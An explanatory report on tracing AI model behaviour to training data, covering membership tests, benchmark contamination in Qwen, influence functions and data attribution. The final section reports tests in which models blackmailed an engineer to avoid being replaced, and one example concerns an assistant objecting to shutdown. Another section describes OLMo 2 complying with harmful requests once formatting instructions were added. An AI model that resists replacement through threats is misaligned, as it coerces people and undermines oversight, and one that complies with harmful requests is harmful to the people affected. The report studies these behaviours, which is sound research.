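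*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the comparison Zhang and colleagues had called impossible. The experiment used the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and then midtrained on 50 billion. The Institute released the checkpoint from between the two stages, the data, and the random seed that fixed the order of the data.

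Banaei and colleagues repeated the midtraining from that checkpoint with a small change to the data. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand. The researchers chose at random which document in each pair to insert into the training data and which to hold out. The inserted documents replaced 0.197 per cent of the positions in the training sequence, and everything else stayed the same. The Institute's own released run used the same seed, so it served as the counterfactual in which no documents were inserted.

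The main results come from 4,832 of the pairs, in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document had appeared before. To check for earlier appearances, the team searched 8.3 tebibytes of the model's earlier training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates that turned up. Outsiders can't do this search for a model whose training data is undisclosed.

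Training on a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to its held-out partner, which makes each token about 2 per cent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 per cent of nearly 5,000 pairs, too large a share for chance to be a plausible explanation.

Individual documents were harder to identify. The reference ratio, calculated against the twin, had an AUC of 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, it identified only 3.8 per cent of members. The gain from training is small compared with how much it varies between documents (the standard deviation is 0.0309), so most members have scores that non-members could reach by chance.

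These are the results for weaker references, with the number of matched pairs needed to test a whole collection, which is discussed below:

| Comparison model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin (same data and order) | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Another official run (same data, different order) | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The published checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
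| None (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

Scores without a reference did little better than chance. Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.527 and the best of them 0.566, where 0.5 is chance. In Yi and Li's tests on WikiMIA, average AUCs had ranged from 0.61 to 0.67 for the loss and from 0.65 to 0.72 for Min-K%. Dates may not explain the whole gap, because the models and texts were different and training may have repeated old Wikipedia articles many times. But the gap is about what one would expect if much of the earlier success had been spurious.

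Adjusting for the noise in each document's score improved the test, raising the share of members caught against the twin from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent. Setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised it to 16.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 31.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from short texts. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio caught 52 per cent of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5 per cent of full research papers. Banaei and colleagues added these analyses after settling their original plan, so the analyses need repeating. Separate thresholds also require a supply of known non-members from each type of source.

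Post-training removed little of the trace. The team trained both models into assistants using the official recipe, and 89 per cent of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697. Later midtraining removed more of it. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. Their peak was also higher, because each document changes the model's weights more early in midtraining, and the higher peak and greater loss nearly cancelled out in the finished model.

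The results are hard to extend to pretraining. If OpenAI or Meta trained on the retracted article early in pretraining, trillions of tokens may have followed it, but the experiment covers only 50 billion. The experiment also used a small model and placed each document at the start of a training window, which may have made detection easier.

### What is missing for Llama or a closed model

The last row of the table describes the only test that everyone with a model's weights can run. Nobody investigating a finished model has its exact twin. Banaei and colleagues had one because they trained the altered model themselves. A researcher making the second row's reference for Llama would need Meta's data mixture, its training recipe and a very large computing budget. Even the 0.745 may be optimistic, because that run used exactly the right data, which an outsider would have to reconstruct from a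 report.

A published checkpoint from partway through training would be the easiest real reference to use, but Meta has released its finished Llama models without these checkpoints. The researcher could use an older Llama or another company's model instead, but she couldn't check whether its developer had trained it on the same article. If both models had learned from the article, much of the difference she was looking for would disappear. She also can't search Meta's corpus, so she would have no texts verified as absent from it to use in setting the threshold. With a closed model that returns only text, she couldn't calculate the ratio at all.

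Even with the twin, a flagged document is less incriminating than it sounds. Imagine that she tests 1,000 articles, of which 10 per cent were in the training data:

1. Of the 100 members, the test flags 3.8 per cent, or about 4.
2. Of the 900 non-members, it flags 1 per cent, or 9.
3. Of the 13 or so flagged articles, about 30 per cent were in the training data.

The flag has tripled the probability that an article was a member, from 10 to 30 per cent. That helps an outsider decide which articles to look into first, but a flagged article is still probably not a member. With the loss alone, which catches 1.4 per cent of members, the probability would be about 13 per cent, so the test would have added little. The result also depends heavily on what share of the candidates were members, which an outsider rarely knows. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if half were members, 79 per cent of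 flagged documents would be members, but if only 0.2 per cent were, fewer than one in a hundred would be.

The test is much better at detecting documents that appear repeatedly in the training data. The team inserted some research papers several times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. With thresholds set on papers alone, the test caught 6 per cent of members after one copy, 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight. If 10 per cent of candidates were members with eight copies each, about 90 per cent of flagged papers would be members. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level and the threshold depended on one or two held-out papers.

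Without the corpus, the researcher wouldn't know how many copies of the retracted article had survived deduplication, so she couldn't tell which of these rates applied to her result.

### Testing a whole collection

The researcher may care less about a single article than about whether the developer trained on a newspaper's archive or a particular forum. Effects too small to be useful for one document add up over many, because the random variation averages out. With the twin as reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for a test that would detect training on the collection 80 per cent of the time if it had happened, and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it hadn't. With only the published checkpoint, it took 87 pairs.

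A newspaper can easily supply 87 articles, but it is hard to find each one a partner that differs only in that the developer didn't train on it. Banaei and colleagues show that the test can go badly wrong without such partners. About 90 per cent of the text they inserted came from research papers, which made the model better at research papers in general. Even papers they hadn't inserted gained 0.0421 per token, more than the extra 0.0232 that an inserted paper gained over its partner. When they compared 13 of these unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

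Collecting more documents doesn't fix this, because the whole collection shifts in the same direction. If Meta trained Llama on dozens of political forums but left out the one the researcher suspects, that forum's posts could still look like training data when compared with posts from a cookery site. She would need posts from the same forum and period, on similar subjects, that Meta certainly didn't use. A forum's owner might have some in a private section. An outsider would probably have to use posts written after the cut-off date, which has the same problem as WikiMIA.

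### Contamination and the Qwen dispute

If a benchmark was in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memorization instead of ability. A dispute over Alibaba's Qwen models that began in 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to determine whether this has happened.

The dispute concerns reinforcement learning in which a model attempts mathematical problems and a program rewards each correct answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models given random rewards improved little or got worse. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so whatever helped Qwen must already have been in the model.

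*Spurious Rewards* offers an explanation based on clipping, a limit on how far each token's probability can move in one round of training. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the tokens in the better-rewarded answers more probable. To avoid sudden jumps, clipping limits each token's probability to, for example, within 20 per cent of its old value. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes should cancel out, but clipping leaves a bias. A token with an old probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and on average the clipped update pulls it back from either one. A token with an old probability of 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the upper limit never applies and the only pull left is upwards, so tokens the model already favoured become even more probable.

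On this account, Qwen tended to work through problems in code without running it, which was useful. The share of answers written this way rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, even when the rewards were spurious.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept the clipping bias but think that it brought out memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a third explanation, that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and the gains depend on the model's strength, since they also appear in some models outside the Qwen family. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen base model did much worse when they put questions into the official chat format, so part of the improvement may be the model recovering a level it could already reach without that format.

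Wu and colleagues tested for contamination by cutting off the end of each benchmark question and having the models complete it. In one case they supplied only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, asking how many values of n make 2 to the power of 24 a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part exactly.

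| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 39.2% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 36.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

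Given only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the correct answer 53.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. Mathematical skill does not plausibly explain correct answers to questions with the last 40 per cent missing. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

This test is a form of extraction, and it avoids most of the problems with membership scores. Some endings are easy to guess, and Llama completed 17.8 per cent of MATH-500 questions when given 80 per cent of the text. But guessing can't explain the gap between Qwen's 54.6 per cent and Llama's 3.8 per cent. Qwen's training data almost certainly contained many of these questions, probably with solutions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern for the later Qwen3-8B, and no sign of memorisation in Llama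 or OLMo.

Whether memorisation caused the improvement under random rewards is less clear. Wu and colleagues tested this by generating new arithmetic problems, with up to 20 steps each, that could not have been in any corpus. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers caused performance to collapse. They conclude that strong mathematical ability can't explain the original result, because Qwen was just as capable on the new problems and random rewards didn't help.

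That conclusion is somewhat premature. The new problems are long calculations, unlike the word problems in MATH-500, and the team also had to replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. Reasoning in code without running it might help a model with word problems but not with an arithmetic expression containing ten operations. In that case, random rewards could fail on the new problems even if contamination had played no part in the original gains.

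*Spurious Rewards Paradox* reports the most dramatic changes under spurious rewards on Minerva Math and MATH-500, yet Qwen could complete hardly any Minerva Math questions. The corpus may still have contained them, since a failed extraction doesn't show absence. Alternatively, the gain on Minerva Math may have had another cause.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, inferred that there was no contamination because none of its own training datasets appeared among the sources Alibaba listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, because a developer could collect a dataset in an ordinary web crawl without listing it by name. Wu and colleagues note that GitHub repositories store benchmark problems alongside their official solutions.

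In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still called the question open, partly because the studies had used different prompts, clipping rules and models. It added that any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

### What the Qwen corpus would have settled

With the corpus, anyone could have searched for the 500 questions in MATH-500, counted the copies and checked whether the solutions were next to them. This would mostly have confirmed what the tests with truncated questions already suggest, that MATH-500 was in the training data. The same search would have shown whether Minerva Math was there too, which is still unknown.

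The search would have been more useful for choosing between the explanations. Researchers could have divided each benchmark into questions that were in the corpus and those that were not, and compared how much Qwen improved on each group under random rewards. If nearly all of the improvement had been on questions from the corpus, memorisation would have been the obvious explanation. If Qwen had improved equally on both groups, its habit of reasoning in code would have been a much more plausible explanation, and researchers could have checked how much mathematics worked out in code the corpus contained. Neither result would have been conclusive, because questions that many websites copy may also be easier. But researchers could have compared questions of similar difficulty, which would have left far fewer possible explanations.

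Alibaba could have made this comparison possible without releasing the corpus by searching it for benchmark questions and reporting which ones appeared, known as the train-test overlap. No company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index had adequately disclosed its overlap. Wu and colleagues recommend testing on uncontaminated benchmarks and on several families of models. That protects future studies of training methods, but it doesn't explain existing results.

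An overlap report would have to be fairly detailed. Given only a single percentage for each benchmark, readers would know to distrust a score but couldn't separate the contaminated questions from the clean ones. The developer would also need to explain what counts as a match. The 40-word rule that Banaei and colleagues used is sensible for research papers and Wikipedia pages, but the question about 2 to the power of 24 is only about 20 words long, so a search under that rule could miss an exact copy in the corpus.

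## Tracing a behaviour to training documents

A membership test starts from a document that somebody already suspects was in the training data. Often an outsider has only the behaviour, such as the false claim about tax, and wants to know which training documents contributed to it. Researchers call this search training data attribution. The main methods compare an output with training documents by wording, by the changes each would make to the model's weights, or by the activity each produces inside the model.

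### Searching the corpus for the model's words

The simplest approach is to look for the model's own words in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it covers the text from every training stage, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It processes each answer in five steps:

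1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long matches and matches with rare words count as distinctive.
3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match.
4. It merges overlapping matches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents containing the rarer words of the prompt and answer.

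The search is fast because the team sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. Searches took about 4.5 seconds per answer, for answers averaging 458 tokens. If OLMo 2 made the claim about tax, the researcher could see whether the same wording occurred in its training data and, if so, usually get the address of the page it came from.

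Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits. The model could have learned the phrase elsewhere in its training data or assembled it from common words. A match can also mislead about a document's content, because a page that quotes the tax claim to debunk it matches just as well as one that asserts it.

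The search also misses sources the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this with code whose variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke the match into shorter pieces that many documents shared. The search could miss differently worded forum remarks for the same reason.

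### The influence formula

Influence functions estimate how the model's answer would change if a document were added to its training data or removed. Retraining the model once for each document would measure this, but nobody can do that for billions of documents. Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to deep learning from statistics in 2017. The method uses only the finished model and the training data. For a training document z and a query q, meaning a prompt together with the model's answer, the score is:

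score(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on document z, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes z more probable. If g(q) points the same way as g(z), the same change also makes the answer more probable.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, moving the weights far would greatly raise the loss on the other documents, so one document can't move them much. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this by reducing the score for such changes and raising it for changes that barely affect that loss.

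The score divided by the number of training documents estimates how much the answer's log-probability would rise if one more copy of z were added to the training data, or fall if one were removed.

Suppose a tiny model has two weights and 100 training documents. The first weight controls the style of a news report, and the second links the community's name to tax evasion. The model makes the tax claim in the style of a news report. These numbers are invented:

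| | News style | Name linked to tax evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the model's answer | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of page A, a news report about something else | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient of page B, a forum post making the claim | 0 | 1 |
| Curvature of the training loss | 8 | 0.5 |

1. Multiplying the gradients alone gives page A a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 and page B a score of 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The irrelevant news report looks four times as important.
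2. Dividing each product by the curvature gives page A a score of 4/8 = 0.5 and page B a score of 1/0.5 = 2. (Division is enough here because the two weights don't interact.)
3. One more copy of page B would therefore raise the answer's log-probability by 2/100, making the answer about 2 per cent more probable. Another copy of page A would make it only about 0.5 per cent more probable.

Another news report barely changes the weight for news style because many documents depend on that weight, while the forum post changes the other weight more because few documents depend on it.

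### Making the formula usable

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum, where any small change to the weights would increase the loss, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. The Hessian is also too large to calculate. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 quintillion entries.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gets around both problems for models with up to 52 billion parameters. It replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, and adds a small constant, called damping, so that the matrix can always be inverted. With these changes, the score estimates what would happen if the model learned z slightly better while staying close to its current weights and outputs, which may differ from the result of retraining without z.

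They used an approximation called EK-FAC to reduce the size of the matrix. It treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. They still had to compute a gradient for every document they wanted to score. For most queries they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, a small fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some that were more influential than those they found.

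One query was an AI assistant's answer objecting to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but covered unrelated subjects, including the Church of England in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. A search for matching text would probably have missed both, since they shared few words with the answer.

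These scores are for pretrained models, all smaller than the one behind the assistant that gave the answer. They help explain how a model could learn to give such an answer, but not why post-training didn't remove it.

Influence was also spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose scores the team plotted, no single sequence would have raised the answer's log-probability by as much as 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these answers from many examples together. If the tax claim is similar, the researcher should expect to find many weak contributors and perhaps no single article responsible.

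### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searches a whole pretraining corpus. The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of C4, split into 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how closely two gradients align. It also scales the gradients to the same length, so that a few passages with very large gradients don't rank highest for every query. The compressed gradients total about 24 trillion numbers, but the team could compute them once and reuse them for every query.

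Researchers compared two methods, TrackStar and BM25, for tracing thousands of facts to training passages, such as the country where Carleton College is located. BM25, which doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. They measured this effect by training the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and checking how much more probable the correct answer became. This test is convenient, but a step taken after training may not have the same effect as the passage had during training.

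Many of the influential passages did not contain the fact. Some strengthened the model's association between a type of question and a type of answer, and others made a common name more probable. The two kinds of ranking were more alike for larger models and for models trained on more text.

The size of the search also matters, because a method that works on a few hundred hand-picked documents may be useless on a full corpus. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older influence method, with about 300 wrong candidates per fact, it had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. (This score is 1 if the first correct sentence is always at the top of the list, and 0.5 if it is always second.) When they ran TRAK on all 19.6 million sentences in their collection, the score fell to 0.001.

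The influence formula also applies to quantities other than the probability of an answer, as long as they depend smoothly on the weights. The researcher could apply it to the strength of the internal feature that links the community's name to tax evasion, and so connect the mechanism she found to the text that produced it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen, Luo and Pan on mechanistic data attribution, which traces interpretable units inside a model to their origins in training. Using the formula for a feature would involve the same approximations as using it for an answer.

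### Checking influence scores by retraining

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) reported a more direct check of attribution methods. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then removed the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences had probably made the difference there. A good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top.

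The removed sentences usually had higher average influence scores than other text, but the top of each ranked list was much less reliable. For sentences with openings such as "There are few" and "There are many", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached 30 per cent, while BM25 reached 100 per cent. For facts, the best result was 35 per cent in one corpus and 26 per cent in Wikipedia, and BM25 did worse.

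With the most consistent method, K-FAC (a simpler version of EK-FAC), 66 per cent of the top ten sentences for facts in Wikipedia named only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19 per cent named both. Some of these sentences were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling all gradients to the same length probably contributed to this, because it gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

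The figures for facts may understate how well the methods work. Only sentences naming both things in a fact counted as correct, but the team had also removed sentences naming just one of them if it was fairly rare. Some of the apparent mistakes could have helped to teach the fact. Removing the evidence for facts had surprisingly little effect, lowering accuracy on the facts each corpus supported by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sometimes it helped. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to pick Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic.

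Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and worked on a small scale, so these percentages might not apply to a large assistant. Their results do suggest that the researcher shouldn't accept a list of ten influential documents as an explanation without reading them.

Coalson and colleagues (2025), as described by Matlin and colleagues, had a similar problem in a study of toxic language. They used influence functions to rank training documents by their influence on toxic output from a model with 160 million parameters. Training without the top 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Training without the top half reduced it by 33 per cent, but worsened perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by 21 per cent.

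The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues selected individual tokens and penalised them during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Influence functions had therefore detected a real connection between training text and toxicity, but a document could rank highly because of a few words unrelated to the behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence scores poorly predicted the effect of removing or reweighting data.

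### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

The clearest success in tracing an unexpected behaviour to data comes from post-training. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied the preference training of OLMo 2, in which the model learns from 378,341 pairs of better and worse answers. The findings are about these pairs, not the pretraining corpus. The Allen Institute made the pairs by sampling answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. For each prompt, it used the best answer as the accepted one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

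Xiao and Aranguri's method uses activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. They ran each pair of accepted and rejected answers through the model as it was before preference training, and subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the accepted answer's. The difference is the direction in which that pair pushes the model. They did the same for real users' prompts, subtracting the activations for the answer the model gave before preference training from those for the answer it gave afterwards. If the two directions were similar, the pair probably contributed to the change in behaviour.

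They first grouped prompts and pairs with similar directions, without deciding in advance what to look for. One group came from the model learning to put section titles in bold, and another from it learning to write longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The model had refused these requests before preference training but complied with them afterwards.

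Further tests showed that the model sometimes complied with dangerous requests when users added harmless formatting instructions, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 such prompts, 7.63 per cent of its answers were harmful. The rate was close to zero before preference training. After training, it remained low for the same requests without the added instruction, so safety tests that use only the bare request would miss the problem.

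To find the cause, they averaged the directions from 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour and ranked every pair by its similarity to the average. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with an answer that complied with a harmful request marked as better than a refusal. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers afterwards; the original figure was 7.63 per cent.

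| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 labels switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 | None |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 | $30 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 | $320 |
| AI judge rating toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by activations cut the harmful rate by 63 per cent, and switching their labels cut it by 78 per cent. This is good evidence that these pairs, as a group, helped to cause the behaviour. However, switching 30,000 labels at random cut the rate by 35 per cent, so finding the right pairs explains only part of the 78 per cent reduction. Switching labels also lowered scores on a set of mathematics problems from 72.5 to about 68 per cent.

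The best method depended on how many pairs were removed. The gradient method did better than the activation method when 3,000 pairs were removed, but much worse when 30,000 were. Asking an AI judge which answers were toxic also worked well, without tracing the model's behaviour. This requires only being able to read the data and knowing what to look for.

Xiao and Aranguri could also see which of the 20 models had written the harmful examples, because the Institute's data recorded this. They removed every pair from the four models most overrepresented near the top of the ranking. With a variant of the activation method, this cut the harmful rate by 85 per cent.

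They chose OLMo 2 because the Institute had released its post-training data, its training code and the checkpoint from before preference training. They describe OLMo as the only recent, competitive family of open models with all three available. Someone could find the same harmful behaviour in Llama by testing it, but would have no preference pairs to rank or correct. The success also doesn't carry over directly to pretraining, which uses billions of documents that don't come in accepted and rejected pairs.

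### Different methods produce different lists

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods. They fine-tuned seven models on five datasets and had each method rank the same 1,000 documents. The methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, word overlap, or similarity measured by a separate text-comparison model.

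Methods of the same kind produced moderately similar rankings, but rankings from different kinds had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same kind. Across kinds it was mostly below 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One reason was that word-matching methods often picked up repeated phrases in the prompts, while gradient methods grouped examples that called for similar answers.

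Differences between the methods' rankings don't show which method is wrong. The methods measure different relationships, and a random sample of 1,000 documents may contain few that affected a given answer, so the rankings may differ mostly in how they order irrelevant documents. Comparisons on known answers don't show which method is better overall either. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

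Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. If a developer blamed the tax claim on a pirated newspaper article, or an opponent blamed it on the developer's own user data, each might find a method that supported their explanation. An outsider judging either explanation would need to know which methods they had tried, and preferably what happened when the suspect data was removed.

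### Searching a proxy corpus

Outsiders don't have the Llama or GPT-6 Astra training documents that these methods would rank. They can instead search a proxy corpus, a public body of text that may overlap with the undisclosed one. Common Crawl, which OpenAI used for Astra, is an obvious choice.

Suppose the researcher searches Common Crawl and finds 40 pages that make the tax claim in almost the same words as Astra. She still has no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on any of them, since it may have filtered them all out. If she finds nothing, the claim might still have come from licensed text, users' conversations or synthetic data, none of which would be in Common Crawl.

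Liu and colleagues make a similar point about Google's Gemini app, which can check an answer against Google Search. The search results change over time and differ from Gemini's training data, so they are less useful for studying the model.

With an open-weight model such as Llama, she could also calculate influence scores for the 40 pages, using public text to estimate the curvature. The scores could easily mislead her, because the formula estimates the effect of adding a document and so gives a score to any text, including pages written after Llama was trained. A high score would suggest that a page could push Llama towards the tax claim, not that it had done so. The membership tests available to outsiders are too weak to show whether a particular page was in the training data. She couldn't calculate the scores for Astra without its weights.

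She could instead check whether Olmo 3 makes the same claim and, if it does, trace it there. Any documents she found would at least have been in Olmo's training data. They might suggest where to look for the source of Llama's claim, but two models can learn the same falsehood from different pages.

### How much would full access help?

If Meta released Llama's corpus, the easiest improvement would be to search its text. OLMoTrace does such a search on a single machine with 64 virtual processors, no graphics processors and 40 terabytes of disk space. The researcher could find and count copies of the retracted article and see how much other text contradicted it. No proxy can provide this information, and obtaining it doesn't require an unreliable estimate of influence.

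Influence functions would be much harder to use. Olmo 3's pretraining run used 37 times as many tokens as the corpus that Chang and colleagues searched. A scan of 10 million sequences, like those Grosse and colleagues ran, would cover less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Liu and colleagues chose to match text partly because they considered influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens.

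Checking the results takes even more computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in a study of how models learn grammar. A single training run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took nearly 1.4 million. There may also be no simpler way to check attributions for a long answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that such an answer can combine facts, style and structure that don't come from any one example, so there is no list of correct documents to compare with those the method picks.

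An unreliable ranking is far more useful when someone can read the documents it picks out, so having the corpus would probably help explain a behaviour even though these methods disagree so much. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking put pairs with obviously wrong labels near the top, and they could test their explanation by correcting the labels. In a pretraining corpus, the researcher might find that the highest-ranked pages were mostly forum posts confusing the community with another group that has a tax exemption. She couldn't be sure from the ranking that those posts had caused the claim, but she could test this by training a smaller model without them.

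## Testing causes by training models on altered data

Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large assistant to see what it would have done without certain documents, so researchers train small models on altered corpora or give an existing model extra training on new text. They have used these methods to study whether text about hostile AI teaches models to behave that way, a question that became prominent after tests in which assistants resorted to blackmail.

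### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test that placed its new model, Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company. According to Fortune (2025), the model had access to company emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal private information about the engineer.

Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on other developers' models. Its June 2025 report, *Agentic Misalignment*, found that in one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

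Rates this high in models from five developers suggest a shared cause, and public web text is an obvious candidate because all five train on it. But developers also use similar post-training methods, and some train on text from each other's models. The test could also be the shared cause, since it presented every model with a threat and a secret it could exploit. In one transcript, the model wrote that its goal was to serve American interests, that it couldn't do so once decommissioned, and that it should therefore use the affair. A model could reach that conclusion by pursuing its assigned goal too single-mindedly, without imitating any fictional AI.

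The differences between developers are probably less informative than the similarity. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn against ranking models by the results of their follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which used new scenarios. They refined each scenario against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it misbehave.

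### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*, a post from May 2026. They had considered three hypotheses:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. Claude had carried over bad habits from other training, such as training to improve its capabilities.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on its pretraining prior, meaning the tendencies it had from pretraining.

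They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using tools to carry out a task. On their account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way it expected an AI in such a story to act.

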